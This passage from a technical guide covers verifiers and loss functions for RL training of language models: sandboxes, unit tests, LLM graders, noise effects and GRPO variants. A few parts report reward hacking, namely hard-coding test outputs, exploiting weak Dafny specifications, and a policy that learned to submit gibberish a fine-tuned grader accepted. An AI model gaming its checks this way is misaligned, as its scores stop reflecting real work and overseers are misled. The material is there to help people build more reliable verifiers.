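For programming problems, the verifier runs the model's code against unit tests, each of which calls the program with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. Before running the tests, the training code extracts the program from the rollout, usually from a marked code block, and checks that it parses.

The program may loop forever, fill the memory or delete files, so it has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with resource limits. Skywork's sandbox runs each program in a separate process, rejects code with syntax errors before running it, and kills any process that uses more than 50 GB of memory. A home machine needs a far lower cap. A separate process protects the training run from a crash, but it doesn't stop the program from reading or deleting files. A container without access to the network or the training directory protects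 the files better.

A time limit ends infinite loops, but if it is too tight, a correct program may fail because the machine is busy running fifty others, and the reward then depends on the load. The sandbox can also cause false negatives. Skywork's first version ran tests in parallel in a way that sometimes crashed and returned wrong results, and the team found that another project's sandbox occasionally failed correct solutions.

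Tests examine only the inputs that their author thought of. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of what slips through:

- Expanding the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold lowered models' pass@k by up to 19.3 to 28.9%.
- The original tests of MBPP, another set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the samples from a base model that a longer test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were actually wrong.
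- For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects, a deliberate search found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

The MBPP result also points to a flaw in the longer test suite, which evidently rejected many correct programs. A test can accept only one output when the problem allows several, a case that Skywork's sandbox doesn't handle. Tests written by a language model need particular care. When one project had a model write extra tests to close loopholes, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix.

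Some of the tests should stay hidden from the model. If the prompt shows every test, the model can write a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. The usual compromise is to show one or two tests, so that the model knows the function's name and input format, and to score the program on others.

The verifier can require a program to pass every test or report the fraction it passes. Plesner and colleagues used the fraction in their experiments on MBPP, where each problem has three tests, and subtracted 0.25 if the answer contained no Python code block. Like other forms of partial credit, the fraction can distinguish between programs that fail. But it can also give credit to a function that ignores its input, since one that always returns "True" may pass half the tests for a yes-or-no problem.

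Faulty tests cause many more wrong rejections under all-or-nothing scoring. If each test wrongly fails a correct program 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct program passes all 20 tests only 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Adding tests can therefore increase false negatives while reducing false positives. To remove problems with incorrect tests, the Skywork team kept a problem only if its supplied solution passed every test.

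### Instructions, proofs and short factual answers

A few lines of code can check some constraints in instructions, such as "answer in exactly three bullet points" or "do not use commas", and *Tulu 3* trained on prompts with such constraints. These checks are reliable but measure only whether the response meets the constraint. Three bullet points of nonsense would pass, so a training run that uses these checks also needs some other check on the content.

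Proof checkers come closest to an error-free verifier. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. It certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly. An audit of five Lean benchmarks, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, lists 4,833 potential faults, including statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. Of these, 398 were confirmed mechanically.

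Formal software verification has the same weakness. In his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets a written specification. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models exploited specifications too weak to describe the intended task. After he removed tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its code in response to error messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

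For factual questions, the usual check lowercases the model's answer and a list of accepted answers, removes articles and punctuation, and looks for a match. A correct answer such as "JFK" fails unless it is on the list. Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem, but a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

Another option for free-form answers is to skip the checker and reward the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. The score still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

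### What wrong verdicts do to training

If the verifier rejects a correct answer (a false negative) while another rollout in the group passes, training makes the correct reasoning less likely, as with the unboxed answer to 17 × 24. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, a pass-rate filter will discard the problem as too hard.

False negatives can do more harm as the policy improves. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are correct and the verifier rejects one. If it had accepted all eight, the group would have had no effect. Instead, the verifier's mistake creates the only difference in reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the rejected rollout an advantage of about −2.6, compared with +0.4 for each of the others.

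A false positive raises the probability of a wrong answer and of the reasoning that led to it. If the verifier's errors are random, a short calculation gives the combined effect of both kinds. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so what counts is the gap between the two:

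$$J = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+.$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$, and one that marks at random has $J = 0$. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model of GRPO and conclude that the policy improves when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative. In this model, noise that leaves $J$ positive slows learning but doesn't change the final outcome. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially flipped rewards, the direction of learning also changed at $J = 0$.

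On a limited budget, a run with noisy rewards may end before it matches one with clean rewards. For those experiments at $J = 0.3$, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The noisy runs might have caught up with more training, but a fixed GPU budget covers only a fixed number of steps. False positives also lowered the score more than false negatives did at the same $J$, which is a reason to prefer a strict verifier when in doubt.

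Plesner and colleagues tested how much noise is tolerable. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others with accurate verdicts. In the main experiment, the code inverted the test results for an entire group at once with a given probability. The average score was 0.890 with clean rewards and stayed within one percentage point of that at the noise rates tested up to 20%. It was two points lower at 30% and fell sharply from 40%. Each average comes from three to six runs, and the 95% interval at 20% noise spans a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss at that rate could be more than one point.

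Whole-group errors are comparatively harmless. Inverting every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.2$, it is 60% of its correct size and still has the correct sign. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual rollouts instead, 10% noise cut the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, although only two runs support that figure.

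The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* don't fully support its title, because the code drew new random errors every time a problem came up, so they tended to cancel. A real verifier that can't parse an answer will fail to parse it every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examines such persistent errors across six base models, using answer keys that contain a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average over five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The study also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers collected for such keys were correct. Leaving these in makes a dataset less noisy than it appears, which may explain some earlier claims that RLVR tolerates almost any noise.

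The effect of incorrect rewards also depends on the policy model. In another experiment that the survey covers, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the reassuring results may not carry over to other model families. None of those results cover errors that the policy can learn to trigger, which can ruin a run even if they are rare at the start.

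### When a language model does the grading

A language model used as a grader can match "3 hours" with "180 minutes" without a hand-written rule. Using one takes the least compute when the rule-based checker marks every rollout and the grader rechecks only the rejected ones. A grader with 1.5 billion parameters takes about 3 GB of GPU memory in 16-bit precision, plus working space.

Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. Math-Verify alone brought the average over six mathematics benchmarks to 55.0. Adding a distilled 1.5B model as the grader raised it to 57.3 and lengthened training by 25.7%. On the science data, where Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct answers, the grader added 3.6 points. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, another 1.5B grader that rechecks rejected answers, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer. TinyV's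 developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more mixed results in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They compared a rule-based checker, a language model that graded every answer, and a checker with "appeals", in which TinyV rechecked a random sample of the rejected answers. They averaged the scores over six mathematics benchmarks and five random seeds.

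| Starting model | Before | Rules only | Model grades everything | Rules with appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Letting the model grade everything was worse than using rules for all four, and it left Llama below its starting point. Error rates the same team measured on MATH-500 help explain this. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of 0.50.

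Appeals alone also trailed the plain rules in three of the four cases, probably because TinyV rechecked only about a tenth of the rejections. Most false negatives therefore remained, and the same answer could pass in one rollout and fail in another. The method in the last column uses the appeals to estimate the false-negative rate $\rho^-$, then replaces the usual advantages with fixed weights of $\rho^-$ for an accepted answer and $\rho^- - 1$ for a rejected one. These weights cancel on average for a correct answer, so only wrong answers contribute to the expected update. This method did best for every model, but part of the gain may come from the changed balance between accepted and rejected answers. For a small run, rechecking every rejection is simpler.

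*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 difficult cases and trains models with both kinds of reward. A strong model-based verifier mattered most when the training answers were hard to check. When the answers are numerical, someone with one GPU can usually fix the normalization instead of using a model-based verifier.

A grader's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how it will behave in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their 1.5B grader to mark answers, which improved its precision and recall. But the policy trained with it finished at 55.6, barely above training with rules alone, because after about 450 steps it had learned to submit a single brace or gibberish that the grader accepted. A grader that outputs a verdict without first writing out its reasoning showed no such problem in the same setup.

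For tasks with no single reference answer, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "advises the patient to see a doctor within 24 hours", and a language model acts as the grader, deciding which ones the response meets. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria met. This allows training on medical advice, essays and research summaries, but the grader's verdicts are no longer based on a right-or-wrong answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that on medical rubrics, a weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and missed 6.8% of met ones, as judged by a panel of stronger models. Among the criteria newly credited as the policy changed, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training.

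With a strong grader, that share did not grow, but judges who compared whole responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The criteria had left out something that mattered, and better grading can't fix that. Writing each rubric with a good reference answer at hand helps. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, policies trained with such rubrics scored 35.9, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without a reference answer.

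### Testing the verifier before training

A verifier needs its own tests, and for mathematics they run on an ordinary CPU. The first test is to put each answer from the key in a box and submit it as a rollout, and all of them should pass. The second is a set of hand-written cases, such as these for the question whose answer is 1/2 meter.

| Submitted text | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| `\boxed{1/2}`, `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, `\boxed{0.5}`, `\boxed{0.5 meters}` | 1 |
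| `\boxed{1/2.}`, or a line break inside the box | 1 |
| `\boxed{2}`, then a correction to `\boxed{1/2}` | 1 |
| `\boxed{-1/2}`, `\boxed{0.51}`, `\boxed{0.5 kilometers}` | 0 |
| `\boxed{1/2 or 2}` | 0 |
| nothing, `\boxed{}`, `\boxed{1/2` with no closing brace, `\boxed{1/0}` | 0, without a crash |

Some of the wrong answers used for testing should differ by one from a large correct answer, to catch a tolerance that is too loose. Crashes and timeouts should be counted separately, as Xin recommends. If the code silently scores them as zero, a checker that can't read square roots will seem to be correctly rejecting wrong answers. A model-based grader should also be tested on empty boxes, single symbols and stock phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step". In tests by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44% of answers consisting of empty symbols.

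A code verifier must accept the reference solution, and it should accept it again when the machine is under full load. It must reject an empty function, an infinite loop, a program that exits before the tests finish, and one that hard-codes the visible examples' outputs.

Hand-written cases cover only the failures their author can imagine, so the last check uses real rollouts from the starting model. Suppose the verifier accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts. Someone reads 100 of the accepted answers and finds them all correct, then reads 100 of the 600 rejected answers and finds that ten are correct. That suggests about 60 false negatives, for a false-negative rate of $60/(400+60)$, or 13%. The true share of wrong answers among those accepted could still be as high as 3%, even though the sample contained none.

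When the verifier rejects every rollout for a problem, the problem is worth checking because the answer key may be wrong, especially if most of the rollouts agree on the same answer. Skywork's team extracted the answer again from each problem's written solution and dropped the problem if that answer didn't match the key. They still found broken problems that had passed the pass-rate filter, including "Which number is greater than 0.7" with the options missing. The model had matched the key at least once in 16 attempts, perhaps from memory or by guessing.

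The rates measured at the start may not hold later, because the policy's answers change as it learns. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint and compared the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgments of the same answers. On a small budget, one can instead read twenty accepted and twenty rejected answers at each saved checkpoint.

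## How a group of scored answers becomes an update

A loss function turns the verifier's scores into updates to the model's weights. GRPO's loss starts from the policy gradient, which raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. It adds a limit on how far one batch can move the policy, and a KL penalty. Small runs often omit both, which leaves something close to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

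### The policy gradient

For a single problem $x$, the quantity to maximize is the policy's average reward. Its gradient is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy samples:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

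The code samples a few answers, finds the change in the weights that would raise each one's log-probability, and adjusts the weights in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. Because the reward only multiplies this change, the verifier doesn't need to be differentiable, so any program that scores answers will work.

With rewards of 1 and 0, this version learns only from correct answers. Subtracting a baseline from every reward lets the wrong answers count as well. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$, but it can reduce the noise considerably. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage $A_i$, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the estimate from a group of $G$ answers is

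$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

In Lambert's textbook this takes three lines of PyTorch, which sum the token log-probabilities, multiply by the advantages and backpropagate the negative mean.

Every token in an answer has the same advantage, but the update doesn't affect them all equally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* how it affects the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. If the policy gave the sampled token probability $\pi$, the push on that token's logit is $A(1-\pi)$. With an advantage of 1.29, a token with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.013, and one with a probability of 20% gets 1.03. Most of the update therefore falls on tokens where the policy could easily have written something else.

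An experiment by He and colleagues fits this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers only, using either the tokens where the policy's uncertainty was relatively high or those where it was relatively low. Training on the low-uncertainty tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average AIME 2024 score, and its pass@32 was 12% lower. The experiment covers one model, and they ran it to motivate their own variant of GRPO.

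### A group of eight with three correct answers

GRPO uses the group's average reward, $\bar r$, as the baseline and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the verifier accepts three of eight answers, so the average reward is 0.375.

| | Each of the 3 correct answers | Each of the 5 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| reward minus average | +0.625 | −0.375 |
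| divided by the population standard deviation (0.484) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| divided by the sample standard deviation (0.518) | +1.21 | −0.72 |

For a group of eight answers, the population standard deviation divides the sum of squared deviations by 8 before taking the square root, and the sample standard deviation divides it by 7. Lambert's GRPO code uses PyTorch's default, which is the sample form. For a fixed group size, the two differ by a constant factor (0.935 for groups of eight), so the choice has almost no effect on training.

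When all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the numerators and the standard deviation are all zero. The code adds a small constant to the standard deviation, 0.0001 in Lambert's version, so the advantages are 0 instead of an undefined 0/0.

### Several updates from one batch

Sampling answers is slow, so it is tempting to take more than one gradient step on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO correct for this with a ratio for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

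$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

Without a limit, repeated steps on the same batch could push some ratios very far from 1. GRPO therefore maximizes, for each token,

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest bound. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the policy sampled it, the cases are as follows.

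| Probability now | Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.7 | push up | no push |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | push up | push down |
| 0.39 | 1.3 | no push | push down |

Clipping only removes the gradient for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. It doesn't pull the probability back, and it doesn't limit the gradient for a token whose probability has moved the wrong way. The gradient of $\rho A$ is $\rho A \nabla \log \pi$, so if the probability of a token from a bad answer has risen tenfold, its gradient is ten times the normal size. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) proposes separate bounds for all four combinations of advantage sign and ratio direction, since GRPO bounds only two. A simpler fix is to add a second cap on the ratio. The 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 was trained with a cap of 4, according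 to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which lists settings for reproducing published runs in TRL.

On the first step after sampling, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1. **Clipping therefore has no effect when a run takes only one gradient step per batch.** Lambert notes that many language-model runs take one step, but not all. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, and *Tulu 3* took four for its smaller models and one for its 405B model, to keep training stable.

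DeepSeek-R1 also took 16 steps per batch, by splitting 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts. Its $\varepsilon$ was 10, which left the run almost unclipped. The bounds on the probability ratio were −9 and 11. The ratio can't be negative, so the lower bound could never apply, and the upper bound applied only after a probability had risen elevenfold.

A small controlled test suggests that clipping can still matter a good deal on old data. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K for 80 rounds of 256 rollouts. Four of the setups split each round's rollouts into 32 consecutive updates, so the last update used answers from a policy 32 updates old. The scores are for questions held out from training.

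| Correction for old data | Accuracy with two seeds |
|---|---|
| none needed (one update per round) | 52.6% (one seed) |
| clipped token ratios | 53.8%, 52.1% |
| clipped whole-answer ratios (GSPO) | 52.3%, 53.1% |
| no ratios | 48.1%, 49.1% |
| ratios without clipping | 48.0%, 46.3% |

Both clipped methods beat both unclipped ones with either seed. But the clipped runs made 32 times as many updates as the reference run and ended up no better, so the extra updates didn't help at this scale.

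Theoretical work also treats clipping as a safeguard that doesn't change what the policy ultimately learns. Rad and colleagues show that clipping leaves the main direction of training unchanged if the steps are small enough. In the numerical experiments in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), clipping affected 54 to 100% of samples early in training, but every run settled at the same point as the unclipped update.

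Even with a single step per batch, a mismatch remains in the many setups that generate answers with vLLM, a fast inference engine, and compute gradients with separate training code. The two give slightly different probabilities for the same weights, and the differences build up over thousands of tokens. The usual remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's loss by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, with this ratio capped at a value such as 2. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to TRL's implementation, lists this correction as on by default for vLLM.

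### The KL penalty

Clipping measures distance from the policy that wrote the current batch. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, the frozen copy of the starting point. Computing the exact divergence would mean comparing the two models over the whole vocabulary at every position, so most GRPO code estimates it from the sampled token alone:

$$\hat D_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

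The estimate is zero when both models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the policy gives it 0.60, the estimate is 0.19. If the policy gives it 0.15, the estimate is 0.31. Over tokens sampled from the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ averages 1 and cancels the −1, leaving the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the KL divergence by definition.

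GRPO subtracts $\beta$ times this estimate from the objective, while older RLHF code subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta = 0.001$.

Many reasoning recipes set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the KL penalty. The penalty is useful in RLHF because a reward model is unreliable on text very unlike its training data. An exact checker for a numerical answer doesn't have that problem. Hugging Face cites several studies, including DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, in which training worked without the penalty, and TRL omits it by default. The argument for dropping the penalty is weaker when a language model grades the answers, since the policy can drift towards answers that the grader wrongly scores highly.

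With no KL penalty and one step per batch, the learning rate is the main limit on how fast the policy changes. Hou tried three values with one seed each. At $10^{-5}$, the model finished at 52.6%. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it reached 47.8% by step 30 and then fell to 37.2%. At $3 \times 10^{-6}$, it had reached 45.4% and was still improving when the run ended.

### The length bias

Liu and colleagues (2025) found two biases in GRPO's loss and proposed a version without them, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). One bias arises because the original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each answer and then across answers, which gives every answer the same total weight regardless of length. In the group of eight, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77, which works out to −0.0039 per token if the answer has 200 tokens and −0.00039 if it has 2,000.

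The loss therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer much less than each token of a short one, and it reinforces long correct answers less than short ones. This favors longer wrong answers, so some of the growth in answer length during a run can come from the loss and not from any benefit of longer reasoning.

Lambert compares three ways of averaging, using a four-token answer and a seven-token answer that have the same advantage. The table gives the size of each token's gradient.

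| Averaging | Token in the 4-token answer | Token in the 7-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| within each answer, then across answers (original GRPO) | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| over all tokens together (DAPO) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| divided by a fixed maximum length, here 7 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.14 | 0.14 |

DAPO's average gives every token in the calculation the same weight, but that weight still depends on how long the other answers are. Dividing by a constant instead, usually the maximum answer length, removes that dependence too.

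Gradient accumulation can undo the correction. A small GPU often processes one answer at a time and adds up the gradients before changing the weights. If the code averages over the tokens in each answer separately, the result is the original per-answer average. To avoid this, the code has to divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, counted in advance, or by a constant.

### The difficulty bias

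The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of a group's answers are correct, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, correct answers have an advantage of $1-p$ and wrong ones $-p$. Adding up the absolute values gives the average weight per answer:

$$\text{without the division: } p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

$$\text{with the division: } \frac{2p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

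The last two columns below show each problem's total weight as a share of its weight when half its answers are correct.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantages with division (correct, wrong) | Advantages without (correct, wrong) | Weight with division | Weight without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87, −0.26 | +0.94, −0.06 | 48% | 23% |
| 4 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 87% | 75% |
| 8 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | 100% | 100% |
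| 15 | +0.26, −3.87 | +0.06, −0.94 | 48% | 23% |

With or without the division, a problem has the most weight when the policy solves it half the time. The division flattens the weights, roughly doubling the relative weight of a problem with one correct answer in 16. It does the same for a problem with one wrong answer in 16, where the policy has little left to learn.

With large groups, the expected update without division by the group's standard deviation follows the gradient of the pass rate $p$. With the division, it follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which is steeper when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The division therefore changes what training maximizes across a set of problems, and neither choice is simply a mistake. Lambert objects to removing the division because a rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful signal in the batch.

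Verifier errors, however, are a reason not to divide by the standard deviation. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of eight correct answers, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 with the division but only −0.875 without it. The choice hardly matters on a problem set filtered to pass rates between 20 and 80%, where the problems' relative weights run from 80 to 100% with the division and from 64 to 100% without it.

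With rewards of 0 and 1, removing the division at least halves every advantage, because the population standard deviation of the rewards is never above 0.5. In the group of eight, for example, it lowers the advantage from 1.29 to 0.625. Lambert also remarks that removing the division scales the advantages up, much like a higher learning rate, which can hold for larger rewards, such as the 10 and 0 in *Tulu 3*. Hou points out that the Adam optimizer adjusts for the overall size of the gradients, so the shrinkage by itself does little. With a KL penalty, though, it matters, because the same $\beta$ then counts for at least twice as much relative to the reward.

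A third option subtracts each group's average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Because every problem shares that divisor, the updates stay at a steady scale and the problems' relative weights don't change.

Removing the division also makes the advantage almost identical to an older one. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group. A correct answer in the group of eight has two other correct answers among seven, so its advantage is $1 - 2/7 = 0.714$. Dr. GRPO gives it 0.625, and $0.625 \times 8/7 = 0.714$. The same holds for every answer:

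$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)\big).$$

Leaving out an answer's own reward makes the gradient estimate exactly unbiased, but this only multiplies the estimate by a constant 8/7, which makes no practical difference. The two algorithms still differ in that RLOO puts any KL penalty into the reward and doesn't clip.

### DAPO, GSPO and CISPO

Most named variants of GRPO change one or two parts of this loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, lists them by the failure each one targets. It lists DAPO as targeting collapse and falling entropy, where the policy becomes so sure of its choices that its answers stop varying.

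Ordinary clipping contributes to this because its limit is proportional to a token's probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping stops the update from raising it further. A token at 90% has a limit of 108%, so clipping never limits its rise. DAPO raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, which lets rare tokens rise slightly more. It also averages the loss over all tokens, adds a penalty for overlong answers and uses dynamic sampling.

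Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) deals with noisy token ratios. In a long answer, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate the update, or clipping can silence tokens here and there throughout the text. GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

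The bounds are much tighter, at 0.9997 and 1.0004, because an average over many tokens changes very little. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.0004 means the whole answer is now $1.0004^{1000} \approx 1.5$ times as likely. Keeping $\varepsilon = 0.2$ after switching to GSPO practically turns clipping off.

Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) addresses a different weakness. Under GRPO, a token beyond the bound drops out of the update entirely. This can happen to the very tokens that matter, such as an unusual but useful step that the policy is just starting to prefer. CISPO limits the ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the ordinary policy gradient:

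$$\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\, A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

Every token keeps a gradient, and the clip only limits how strongly the ratio can amplify it.

GSPO and CISPO both came from companies training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and are prone to unstable ratios. Lambert expects both methods to help less in small experiments. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) compares answer-level and token-level ratios within its own method. On AIME 2024, the answer-level version scored 17.9% and the token-level version 14.6%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. Averaged across the paper's mathematics benchmarks, the scores were 37.9% and 37.6%.

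Most of this doesn't matter if you take one step per batch. Every ratio is then 1 at the update, so asymmetric clipping, GSPO and CISPO all produce the plain policy gradient, apart from how they average over tokens. Karpathy's nanochat drops the reference model, ratios and clipping entirely. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average, and it averages over tokens.

### Which changes make a difference

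*Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compares such modifications. According to Hugging Face's summary, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch and averaging over all tokens were enough for the plain PPO loss without a critic to consistently beat both GRPO and DAPO.

Hou's experiments on the 1B model give less reason to care. He compared four variants of the loss with two seeds each:

- length normalization by a constant
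- Dr. GRPO
- a version that reinforces only above-average answers
- a version that divides by the group's average in place of its standard deviation

Their mean scores ranged from 49.7 to 53.7%. Dr. GRPO was highest, at 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for the standard loss.

Hou concludes that the differences between variants lie within seed noise. This is reasonable for Dr. GRPO's lead over the standard loss, since the standard loss has only one seed. It is less clear for the full range of variants, because the best and worst means differ by four points, while two seeds of the same variant differ by at most 1.8. Two seeds are too few to tell whether the larger difference is noise. The test also provides little evidence about the length bias, which matters most when answer lengths vary by thousands of tokens, because answers in the standard run averaged between 106 and 136 tokens.

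Other choices had much larger effects in the same setup. The learning rate moved the final score by 15 points. The prompt determined whether the model could learn at all. The untrained model solved 18.3% of the test questions with three worked examples in the prompt, but only 0.08% with none. At 0.08%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and no change to the loss can fix that. For a first run on a small model, time is better spent on the prompt and the learning rate than on comparing algorithms.

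Results at this scale may not carry over to long runs on large models, where small instabilities have more time to build up. Few people have the compute to check. The RLHF Book cites work by Khatri and colleagues (2025) on scaling reinforcement learning, in which single comparison runs can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, while all the training runs in Hou's paper took about 100 GPU hours.

### What TRL does by default

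TRL's GRPOTrainer doesn't run the original GRPO by default. The defaults below come from Hugging Face's guide, Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, and *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of TRL's parameter list from 2026.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `loss_type` | `"dapo"` | averages over all tokens |
| `scale_rewards` | `"group"` | divides by the group's standard deviation |
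| `num_iterations` | 1 | passes over each batch once |
| `epsilon` | 0.2 | clips at 0.8 and 1.2, if ratios move at all |
| `importance_sampling_level` | `"token"` | uses token ratios, not GSPO's |
| `beta` | 0.0 | leaves out the KL penalty and the reference model |

Choosing `"dapo"` changes only the averaging. DAPO's higher clipping bound must be set separately with `epsilon_high=0.28`, and TRL doesn't support DAPO's dynamic sampling. Clipping can take effect even when `num_iterations` is 1 if `steps_per_generation` is larger than `gradient_accumulation_steps`, because the code then spreads one batch of rollouts over several updates.

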